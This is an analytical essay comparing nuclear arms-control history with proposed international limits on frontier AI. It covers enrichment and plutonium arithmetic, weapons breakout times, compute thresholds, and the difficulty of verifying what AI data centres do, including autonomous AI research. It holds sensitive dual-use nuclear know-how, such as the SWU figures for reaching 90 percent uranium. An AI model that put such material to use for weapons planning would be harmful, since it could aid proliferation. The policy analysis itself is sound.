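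Economists had already approached the subject more carefully. Marschak and Schurr (1950) led a study at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group at the University of Chicago. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* compared the cost of atomic and conventional power, including fuel, equipment and initial investment. It then examined what atomic power would change in industries that use a lot of energy, such as aluminium, steel, glass, fertiliser, cement and railways. The last part considered economic development, including whether atomic power could help poor regions industrialise.

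A simple calculation shows why this approach leads to modest estimates. The direct gain from a cheaper input is roughly the share of national income spent on it, multiplied by the fall in its price. Americans spent about $5 billion on electricity in 1950, when GDP was about $300 billion. Assume that half of that paid for generating the power, with the rest going on wires, meters and administration:

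$2.5 billion ÷ $300 billion = 0.8 percent of GDP

0.8 percent × 50 percent price cut = 0.4 percent of GDP

Even free generation would have saved only 0.8 percent, because customers would still have paid for the grid. The calculation leaves out new uses that cheaper electricity might make possible, which is why it helps to study industries separately. Cheaper electricity might allow an aluminium smelter, for which electricity is a major cost, to expand a great deal, but it would make little difference to most factories.

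Officials could reasonably hope for more from atomic power if they expected other fuels to become scarce. Tybout reported that US national income had grown 3.8 times between 1900 and 1950 while energy use had grown 3.5 times. He projected that world energy use in 2000 would be four to nine times its 1952 level. If coal and oil could meet that demand, atomic power was worth only what it saved in cost, but if they couldn't, further growth might depend on it. The early forecasts therefore depended as much on the remaining supply of coal and oil as on the price of a reactor.

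### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower gave these hopes a much larger role in foreign policy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency. The agency would make this material available for medicine, agriculture and electricity, especially in countries short of power. Unlike the Authority proposed in 1946, this agency would not take over national mines and plants, and the nuclear powers would keep their weapons.

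The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its tasks were to promote peaceful atomic energy and to check that its assistance did not serve military purposes. It never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, and governments supplied most reactors and fuel to one another directly. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, and that he also wanted to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the postwar order.

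In 1946, civilian hopes had accompanied a plan to keep the most dangerous technology out of national hands. After 1953, they supported a much weaker form of control and gave governments a reason to help other countries acquire reactors, materials and trained scientists. In 1954, Molotov warned the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that this help would spread the means of making bombs. India used plutonium from a research reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it.

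The comparison with 1946 is a little unfair to Eisenhower, because the stricter plan was no longer available. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Röhrlich notes that several people involved in early nuclear policy believed they could not stop weapons from spreading. For anyone who thought so, sharing the technology under some inspection could seem better than letting countries develop it with none. In her account, governments adopted the controls they were willing to agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones. The exchange of civilian help for restraint later became part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

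### What the AEC forecast and what utilities built

Official forecasts rose steeply in the 1960s. In 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy that the United States might have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. That forecast proved too low. Utilities then began ordering many reactors, and the AEC raised its forecasts far beyond what the utilities eventually built.

| AEC forecast of US nuclear capacity | Forecast, gigawatts | Outcome, gigawatts |
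|---|---|---|
| Made in 1962, for 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| Made in 1967, for 1980 | 120–170 | 52 |
| Made in the early 1970s, for 2000 | about 1,000 | 98 |

Early reactor prices understated the cost of building plants. Between 1962 and 1966 manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices, losing perhaps half of the true cost. Utilities and officials took the low prices as evidence that nuclear power had become competitive. Reactors ordered in 1965 eventually cost about twice their original estimates, and those ordered in 1968 about three times, partly because of inflation. Forecasters commonly assumed that plants would produce about 80 percent of their maximum output, but by 1980 the larger American reactors had averaged 54 percent.

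Such mistakes lasted because the people with the best information had reasons to be optimistic. The AEC and the manufacturers wanted the industry to grow, and utilities could expect to pass many of their costs on to customers. Few outsiders had the data to challenge them until the 1970s, when critics of nuclear power began to publish their own cost studies.

Governments negotiated the NPT between 1965 and 1968, while expectations for civilian nuclear power were rising quickly. Dozens of countries still signed in 1968, under a treaty that let them keep civilian nuclear power, which suggests that high expected economic value was not enough to prevent restraint. It seems to have hindered agreement mainly where a proposal threatened national control of the industry, as the American plan did in 1946.

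### What the nuclear forecasts imply for AI

One reading of this history is encouraging for people who want limits on AI. American officials expected real benefits from atomic energy and still proposed to place about half of the future power industry under an international body. Governments might likewise still consider strict limits on AI, even with trillions in projected economic benefits. A government could also offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint, as the United States tried to do with atomic power.

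The officials of 1946 were offering to give up a civilian nuclear industry that did not yet exist, whereas AI companies have already borrowed money and built facilities based on forecasts. The US government also never had to carry out the Baruch Plan, so its offer is weak evidence of what Congress would have accepted once the plan's international authority started to take over American mines and plants.

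The less encouraging reading is that high hopes helped to defeat the plan and later to spread the technology. The evidence that they helped to spread it is stronger, because the Soviet Union had sufficient military reasons to reject the plan anyway. An AI agreement could face both problems. If an international body with a pro-American majority decided how much compute China could use, Beijing could repeat Gromyko's objection with more force, because AI could affect a far larger share of China's economy than atomic power would have of the Soviet Union's. And a bargain that rewarded countries for restraint with chips, models and training could spread the capability it was meant to limit, as some reactor exports did.

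The hoped-for gain from AI is also larger than the one from nuclear power. In 1950 an economist could see that cheaper electricity would have a limited direct effect, because Americans spent so little of their income on it. By the same reasoning, the limit for AI is much higher, because wages and other payments for work make up around 60 percent of US national income and, in the most ambitious forecasts, AI would do much of that work. If AI did a tenth of the work at half the cost, the direct saving would be about 3 percent of national income, several times what free electricity generation would have saved in 1950. These forecasts may prove as wrong as the AEC's, but the AEC's errors took more than a decade to become obvious, and governments may have to decide whether to limit AI before they know if the forecasts are right.

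## How far could civilian nuclear power be separated from weapons?

Most countries with power reactors have bought their fuel abroad and have not extracted plutonium from their used fuel, so their power programmes gave them no material ready for a bomb. But large-scale nuclear power still needed enrichment plants somewhere, and those plants can also make bomb material. The "sharp distinction" that Klyman and Piliero draw between civil and military programmes therefore comes from how governments organised the industry rather than from uranium and plutonium themselves.

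### Where bomb material can appear

The fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turn ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use. The table traces the uranium needed to run a large, 1,000-megawatt reactor at full output for a year. The quantities are typical figures from *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, a guide by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

| Step | What comes out in a year | Bomb material? |
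|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | 211 tonnes of natural uranium, as oxide powder | No |
| Conversion | The same uranium, as a compound that turns to gas when warmed | No |
| Enrichment | 24 tonnes of uranium at 4.5 percent | Yes, if the operators keep enriching |
| Fuel fabrication | Ceramic pellets in metal rods | No |
| Reactor | Almost 9 terawatt-hours of electricity | Plutonium forms inside the fuel |
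| Storage of used fuel | 28 tonnes, including about 280 kilograms of plutonium and similar elements | Present, but mixed with radioactive waste |
| Reprocessing (optional) | Separated plutonium and leftover uranium | Yes |

Modern safeguards begin later in the fuel cycle than the controls proposed in 1946, which would have covered the mines. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA applies its full procedures once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

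About 90 percent of commercial reactors need enriched fuel, according to Cameco, a Canadian uranium company. Most of the others use heavy water, which absorbs so few neutrons that natural uranium can sustain the chain reaction. Their operators don't need an enrichment plant, but they can refuel many of these reactors while they are running, which makes it easier to remove the fuel early, when its plutonium is best suited to weapons.

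The IAEA also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds such as plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks. Used fuel would take one to three months, and uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235 three to twelve months. These estimates assume the state already has every plant it needs and has tested its methods. A state with only a reactor would usually need years to build the plants it lacks.

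### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Let P, F and T be the kilograms of product, feed and tails, and let xp, xf and xt be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. If the plant loses no uranium, then:

F = P × (xp − xt) ÷ (xf − xt)

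T = F − P

The separative work is the "value" of the two outputs minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P × V(xp) + T × V(xt) − F × V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The value function V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how completely the plant has separated them.

Take one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent) with tails of 0.3 percent:

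F = (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg

T = 218.25 − 1 = 217.25 kg

SWU = (1 × 1.758) + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) = about 193

Repeating the calculation for intermediate levels gives the progress towards that one kilogram:

| Uranium-235 | Kilograms still to process | SWU already spent | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 percent | 24 | 128 | 66 percent |
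| 20 percent | 4.6 | 174 | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 188 | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 | 193 | 100 percent |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, because that is when most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed. Going from natural uranium to 4 percent removes 194 of the 218 kilograms, while going from 20 to 90 percent removes less than four. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), finds that a plant making ordinary fuel at 5 percent has done 71 percent of the work needed to make bomb material. A country can therefore do most of the enrichment for a bomb lawfully, under inspection, while making fuel.

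To compare a fuel plant with a weapons plant, the IAEA's "significant quantity" is a convenient unit. This is the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive: 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the yearly fuel of a 1,000-megawatt reactor at about 140,000 SWU. Suppose that the owners of a plant with exactly that capacity used it for a year to make 90 percent uranium instead, starting from natural uranium with 0.3 percent tails:

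25 kg of uranium-235 ÷ 0.90 = 27.8 kg of uranium

27.8 kg × 193 SWU = about 5,360 SWU

140,000 SWU ÷ 5,360 SWU = 26 significant quantities a year

The first significant quantity would take two weeks. If the owners began with a year's supply of reactor fuel, 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent, the first would take four days, and they could convert the whole supply into about 38 significant quantities in five months. Both calculations ignore losses and the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges, so a real plant would be slower.

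These counts also depend on a threshold that some critics consider far too high. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to divide the IAEA's values by about eight, which would turn the 26 significant quantities into more than 200. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, from an agency chronically short of money. The official threshold therefore partly reflects how much inspection governments will pay for.

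Enrichment is hard to police because fuelling a reactor takes far more capacity than making a weapon. Holdren takes 50 SWU a year as typical of a modern commercial centrifuge. At that rate, fuelling one reactor takes about 2,800 machines, but making one significant quantity a year takes only about 110. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the American strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr, but by the same arithmetic it could have produced 11 to 19 significant quantities a year from natural uranium.

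### Plutonium in used fuel

Every ordinary power reactor makes plutonium, whatever its owner intends. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the standard type, discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing up to 290 kilograms of plutonium. That is 36 significant quantities, more than the enrichment plant in the example could make from natural uranium.

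The main obstacle to making a bomb from used fuel is extracting the plutonium, rather than accumulating enough of it. Plutonium makes up only about 1 percent of used fuel, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plays down the risk on the ground that a bomb's worth would take a very long time to accumulate. But 1 percent of 25 tonnes a year is 250 kilograms, so the 8 kilograms needed for a bomb build up in less than two weeks.

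Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a reprocessing plant can separate them chemically, without centrifuges. Operators cut up the fuel rods, dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent. The uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, while most of the radioactive waste stays in the acid. A further chemical step separates the plutonium from the uranium. But recently discharged fuel gives off enough radiation to kill an unshielded person nearby within minutes, so operators must work by remote control behind thick walls. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. The fuel's radiation fades over several decades, which makes used fuel easier to handle and to steal.

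A power company that doesn't reprocess its used fuel stores it in pools and later in dry containers. The company gives up the chance to recycle the plutonium into new fuel, but that chance has turned out to be worth little. Governments had declared about 379 tonnes of separated civil plutonium by the end of 2024, equal to some 47,000 significant quantities. Britain holds about 140 tonnes, and in January 2025 its government chose to immobilise and bury the stock instead of making it into fuel. At least on the plutonium side, then, most countries could give up reprocessing, the dangerous step, at almost no cost.

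### Can power-reactor plutonium make a bomb?

Reprocessing would be a much smaller worry if plutonium from ordinary used fuel could not explode. Doubts about whether it can explode concern its plutonium-240 content. The plutonium that forms first in a reactor is mostly plutonium-239, the isotope bomb designers want, but some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 percent plutonium-240, compared with about 24 percent in plutonium from fuel that has spent the usual three years or so in a light-water reactor.

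Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully assembled its material, and the bomb then blows itself apart in a weak explosion. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the physicist Emilio Segrè found the isotope in the first reactor-made sample in April 1944. The discovery ended work on a plutonium bomb that would have fired one piece of metal into another. The laboratory turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium together much faster.

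People in the nuclear industry have often treated the contamination as a safeguard. On its plutonium page, the World Nuclear Association calls reactor-grade material "entirely unsuitable" for a bomb, but elsewhere on the page it accepts that the material can certainly be made to explode. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi defends a more careful version of the first claim. He counts a material as usable only if a country can manufacture, test and stockpile weapons made from it, and by that standard he considers inferior plutonium "effectively demilitarized".

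Weapons specialists have mostly rejected that reassurance. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, asked in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (1993) whether terrorists or a state close to having the bomb could use plutonium from light-water reactors. He concluded that a simple design would not be much harder to develop with it than with weapons-grade material. The US Department of Energy stated in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon. It said reactor-grade plutonium is a disadvantage mainly because the device is harder to design, build and handle, more than because it is less effective.

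In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with British plutonium to learn whether reactor-grade material would work in a weapon. The device worked, with a yield below 20 kilotons. This was the one test that might have settled the question, but as Jones (2013) explains, the government released few details, and critics dispute what the test proved. The World Nuclear Association maintains that the plutonium contained less than the 19 percent plutonium-240 that now defines reactor grade. At the time, the term could cover any plutonium with more plutonium-240 than the weapons-grade limit.

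Much of the dispute over reactor-grade plutonium is about whether to ask what a state would prefer or what it could use. A major power with a choice would prefer weapons-grade plutonium, and no country is known to have built an arsenal from reactor-grade material. But a government that wanted a few bombs quickly might accept a lower or less predictable yield, since even one kiloton would devastate a city centre. That possibility is enough to make separated civil plutonium dangerous, and it is why Jones (2018), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, rejects a stark division between usable and unusable grades. The IAEA doesn't rely on such a division either, and applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to all plutonium except a rare type that is mostly plutonium-238.

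The owner of a reactor can also produce better plutonium by removing the fuel after two or three months. In a light-water reactor, that means shutting down far more often than normal, which loses electricity and attracts inspectors' attention. Other designs made this easier. Britain's Calder Hall (opened in 1956) and Chapelcross (1958) supplied electricity to the public and plutonium to the weapons programme. Light-water and heavy-water power stations have no record of supplying weapons programmes, according to the World Nuclear Association. That is broadly right for plutonium, but the United States uses a commercial power reactor in Tennessee to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of its warheads.

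### The hope of denaturing

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 relied on "denatured" fuel for the power stations it left under national control. Time magazine called this idea the "heart & soul" of the plan.

Denaturing meant adding another isotope of the same element to spoil the material as an explosive but leave it usable as fuel. The obvious choice is uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a chemist can't remove the added isotope. Removing it would require an isotope-separation plant, a smaller version of the enormous one at Oak Ridge that had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by the State Department, estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

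The scientists were more cautious than the newspapers. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the report came out, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project experts, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe. They expected building a separation plant and processing enough material to take one to three years, but warned that a country with a hidden plant could do this much faster. For some materials, denaturing would only make a weapon less effective. They concluded that denaturing could add flexibility to a system of controls but could never provide adequate safety alone.

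Denaturing did not make plutonium unusable in weapons, because implosion bombs, the type already used at Nagasaki, could tolerate more plutonium-240 than the public discussion assumed. Later designs could tolerate even more. The plutonium in ordinary used fuel is in effect denatured, because it contains plutonium-240 that nobody can practically separate from the plutonium-239, yet weapons specialists still regard it as bomb material.

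For uranium, the idea of denaturing survived in a weaker form. Low-enriched reactor fuel is denatured uranium-235, and no one can make a bomb from it directly. But reversing the process now takes much less effort. The older gaseous diffusion plants, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. Modern centrifuges use about 50 and fit in much smaller buildings. The 1946 scientists expected this step to require a large industrial project, but it can now be done in a hall that outsiders may not notice. Denaturing with uranium-238 also has a drawback, because some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium in the reactor.

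Even the boundary between safe and dangerous uranium is disputed. The IAEA sets it at 20 percent enrichment, and Holdren considers a bomb at that level possible in theory but hardly practical. Several new reactor designs need fuel just below the limit, and in 2024 a group of American scientists argued in *Science* that such fuel could make a practical weapon. The head of the agency that maintains US warheads replied that the agency aims to evaluate the risk (Salem 2025, *NNSA Administrator responds to Science story on weaponizable HALEU*). The planners of 1946 had written that the line between dangerous and safe activities "will not stay fixed", and they wanted an authority competent to redraw it.

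### Why most countries could do without the dangerous plants

Physics did not keep power and weapons apart, so the separation depended on countries choosing not to build certain plants. Forgoing an enrichment plant was usually cheaper than building one. The World Nuclear Association attributes about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity to enrichment, and a country that buys enrichment abroad still gets the fuel. A country with only one or two reactors would probably pay more to enrich its own uranium, because a plant is expensive and needs closely guarded technology.

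As a result, the industry became concentrated. In 2022 four producers owned 61.4 million of the world's 61.5 million SWU of yearly capacity. Their plants were in seven countries, while about thirty countries ran power reactors. Even the United States, with the largest reactor fleet, has just one commercial enrichment plant. According to Power Magazine, American operators bought 81 percent of their enrichment from abroad in 2024, including 20 percent from Russia.

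Customers gave up independence. Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant with five national owners, but the share gave it no access to the technology, and even its right to the product was restricted. Russia later agreed to supply Bushehr's fuel and take it back after use, which removed the practical need for Iranian enrichment but didn't stop it. Holdren thinks Iran probably wanted its own plants to have a weapons option, to insure against a Russian cut-off and to fuel future reactors. Russia has tried to ease the worry about a cut-off by selling shares in an enrichment centre at Angarsk and keeping a reserve of fuel there, which the IAEA can direct to a country that loses its supply. Such a reserve helps only governments whose main concern is fuel.

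Safeguards made the arrangement easier to trust, though they can detect diversion but not physically prevent it. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up a voluntary additional agreement in 1997 that gives it more information and wider access. The standard rules still leave gaps. A non-nuclear-weapon state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, inspectors check only selected facilities.

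The separation also depended partly on luck in the uranium market. In the early 1970s, American officials were planning a "plutonium economy", in which fast reactors would turn uranium-238 into plutonium and reprocessing plants would recover it for fuel. If uranium had become as scarce as they feared, reprocessing could have become an ordinary part of producing electricity, making civilian nuclear power much harder to separate from weapons. A country that refused to reprocess would then have suffered economically. But uranium stayed plentiful enough for the older reactors, and countries built few fast reactors.

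Being able to separate civilian nuclear power from weapons therefore mainly benefited customers. They could do without the dangerous plants because a few suppliers kept theirs, and states with nuclear weapons owned well over two-thirds of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022. A limit on frontier AI development would fall first on the United States and China, the leading producers. Their nuclear counterparts are the countries that sold enriched fuel to everyone else, and those countries did not have to give up their own plants.

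## Can a threatening AI project be told apart from a commercial one?

Foreign governments can find large AI data centres, because the buildings are big, give off a lot of heat and use as much electricity as a town. But they can't tell from outside what the chips are doing, and the chips' use may change from week to week. An inspector at an enrichment plant can sample the uranium and learn whether it is enriched to 5 or 90 percent, but AI has no equally simple measurement. Limits on computing power are fairly easy to check, but they distinguish projects by size, not purpose. Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), treats fully autonomous AI research as the most worrying activity. This research is developing gradually inside commercial companies, and even well-informed observers disagree about how far it has gone.

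### One cluster through a year

An imaginary company has 100,000 AI chips at one site, which together draw about 150 megawatts. From January to March, it trains a new model. All the chips work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results over fast internal cables, while little data enters or leaves the site.

In April and May the company improves the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the chips now run the model to produce attempts, while the rest update its weights. This work needs much less communication between chips than the original training did, so the company could move some of it to another city.

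From June to August the company uses the cluster to serve customers. It divides the chips into many small groups, each running a copy of the model, and requests arrive over the internet. In September and October the company's researchers take over most of the cluster. Their AI agents write code, start small training runs and analyse the results. An agent that improves the company's next model uses the chips in much the same way as one that writes accounting software for a customer.

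A defence ministry becomes a customer in November. The company adapts the model to military documents, using a small part of the cluster for a few days, and then runs it on a closed network for staff with security clearance.

| Use | Contact between chips | Traffic with the outside | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Constant, across the cluster | Little | Near the maximum, with brief dips |
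| Reinforcement learning | Close within groups, looser between them | Little | High but less even |
| Serving customers | Within small groups | Heavy | Follows the working day |
| AI research | Varies with the experiment | Little | Irregular |
| Defence client | Within small groups | Closed network | Follows the client's demand |

The chips, cooling and power supply stay the same all year. Compute is fungible, meaning its owner can switch it from one use to another, often within hours. A real company would also have all five uses running at once, which would make the differences in the table harder to see.

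Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, is more hopeful about outside observation. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested that satellites and sensors might detect a large training run by its power use, water use and heat. Those signs are weak evidence if clusters that serve customers or run research are just as large and busy. He also expected chips designed for inference to be distinguishable from chips designed for training, which would help if companies used separate chips for the two tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and propose chips that cannot train or run a model without authorisation.

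Even a perfect test for training could show only that a cluster was running a finished model, not whether it was helping to build the next one, because customers' agents and research agents both rely on inference. The company's own records contain that information. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published figures on how it divided its computing between AI development and safety research during one week of July 2026. An outsider could not have worked out that division by looking at the buildings.

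### Limits on training compute

Legislators have mostly set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes operations used in later reinforcement learning. Developers of models above these thresholds must meet requirements such as assessing and reporting risks, but they may still build the models.

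The imaginary cluster would pass both thresholds quickly. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The full three months of training would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Compute thresholds reliably identify frontier developers, since nobody has found a way to build a leading model from scratch with little compute. But they also cover ordinary commercial chatbots. Once the company has trained its model, it can use the whole cluster for automated research, or sell the model to an army, without adding to the total that counts toward the threshold.

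Inference-time computation weakens these thresholds further. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or by running many attempts and choosing the best. If a company stops training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold, and then uses a hundred times as much compute on each difficult answer, the extra compute doesn't count as training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. This is some indirect evidence that inference-time computation matters, though the timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the change.

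*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on Anthropic's internal data, benchmark scores for its unreleased models and interviews with its staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A foreign government that monitored only training compute would have missed the change.

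Better algorithms have a similar effect. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the European threshold. To keep covering that level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips, so more and more ordinary products will pass any fixed threshold, and businesses will ask the regulator to raise it.

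A compute threshold can track the danger more closely if it varies by subject. Hickey points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Such a rule can single out a specialised biology model while placing only a modest burden on the rest of the industry, but it doesn't apply to a general model that has learned biology among other subjects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

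### Limits on cluster size

The same order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, exactly the peak capacity of the imaginary cluster. A cluster's size is easier to verify than the length of a training run, because buildings and power lines are visible. But a limit on size would cover a cloud company's biggest site even if that site only served customers, and would miss a project spread over several smaller ones. The original training is the hardest work to spread out. Reinforcement learning and research agents are easier to spread because they need less communication between distant chips. A limit on single sites will reveal less as companies move more of their computing to those uses.

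Automated research may also need fewer chips than its importance suggests. To illustrate what they fear, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. If a group of eight chips can run 32 copies at once:

10,000 ÷ 32 × 8 = 2,500 chips

That is one-fortieth of the imaginary cluster, and better algorithms would reduce it further. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, probably many more than 2,500, so the whole project would still be large. But the experiments would look like the small training runs that every AI company already carries out.

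### Narrow models and military customers

A rival can also look at what a model can do, since a system that can perform only one task is some evidence of its owner's intentions. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but poorly against longer-range ones. Hickey writes that Vladimir Putin supported its use in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles, and the United States could show that its concern was Iran. But Russia later objected to Aegis sites in Romania and Poland, partly because it said their launchers could also fire cruise missiles.

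A general model's original purpose gives a rival little reassurance, because adapting a finished model takes far less data and compute than training it. Hickey notes that a model that helps with medical diagnosis could also help sort battlefield casualties. Letting a general model reason for longer makes the problem worse, because it can then work through specialised problems that nobody trained it for.

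Some military systems will remain distinct from commercial ones. A drone has to navigate with a small on-board computer and can't wait for a distant data centre, so its software differs from an office assistant's. Hickey therefore thinks governments would do better to limit weapons platforms than models. His precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors count them. Similar limits could work for armed drones or missile guidance, but would do little about planning, weapons research or cyberattacks, for which an army can use the same general model as a bank. A ban on general models would cover those uses, but would also prohibit AI companies' main product.

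The customer list is another possible clue. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, once earned up to 95 percent of its revenue from the armed forces and NASA, so outsiders could guess that military and space needs shaped its chips. Today's AI developers earn most of their money from civilians. A test based on military customers would identify a public contract with a defence ministry, and companies' usage policies can restrict some military work. But an army can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it without a contract. As algorithms improve, it will need fewer computers to do so.

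A more basic problem is that a model with no military customers could still threaten a rival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If a government could take over a company's model in an emergency, rival governments would learn little from the company's customer list for the previous year.

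### How much of a civilian gain reaches the armed forces?

Hickey describes the link between commercial progress and military power as a conversion rate. If an x percent rise in a country's civilian AI capability raises its military capability by y percent, the rate is y ÷ x. Rivals can treat a commercial release as mostly business when the rate is close to 0, but when it is close to 1, the release also strengthens the armed forces, and civilian and military progress are hard to tell apart.

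Suppose a company releases a model that is 40 percent more capable at civilian work:

At a conversion rate of 0.1: 40 × 0.1 = a military gain of 4 percent

At a conversion rate of 0.8: 40 × 0.8 = a military gain of 32 percent

After three such releases, the difference is much larger:

1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 = 1.12, a total gain of 12 percent

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.30, a total gain of 130 percent

An AI company might have had the same plans and customers whether its project was threatening or purely commercial. By comparison, the rate of conversion from civilian to military use was close to zero for a country that expanded its nuclear power stations but had no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

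Hickey judged the rate for AI to be low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for many military jobs, and armed forces had to test them and retrain staff before using them. He expected civilian improvements to reach the military more easily as these barriers fell. The rate could rise abruptly. An army that had held back through several generations of models might adopt all their improvements at once when the models became reliable enough, which would push the rate above 1 for a time. A rival that relied on the low rates of earlier years would then underestimate the threat.

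The conversion rate is more useful for organising the problem than for setting a legal limit. Nobody has a common unit for measuring civilian and military capability, and the rate must vary between fields. It is probably high in cyber operations, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. It is lower where military use depends on new hardware, such as missiles or submarines. An agreement would therefore need many separate estimates, and governments would have reasons to dispute each one.

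### Autonomous research as a red line

MAIM's main red line, intelligence recursion, does not depend on who the customer is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term only for fully autonomous research, not today's AI-assisted research. They single it out because even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI progress into a year.

Drawing the line at autonomous AI research would target the activity that the proposal identifies as dangerous, while letting companies continue to sell today's models to offices, hospitals and even armies. But this research consists largely of inference, so a rule that exempted inference would leave most of it unrestricted. The definition would also exclude very fast research that people still supervised, which could give a country a large lead.

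AI companies are openly working towards the line. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a way to track how much AI research is done by AI. The company rates its work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

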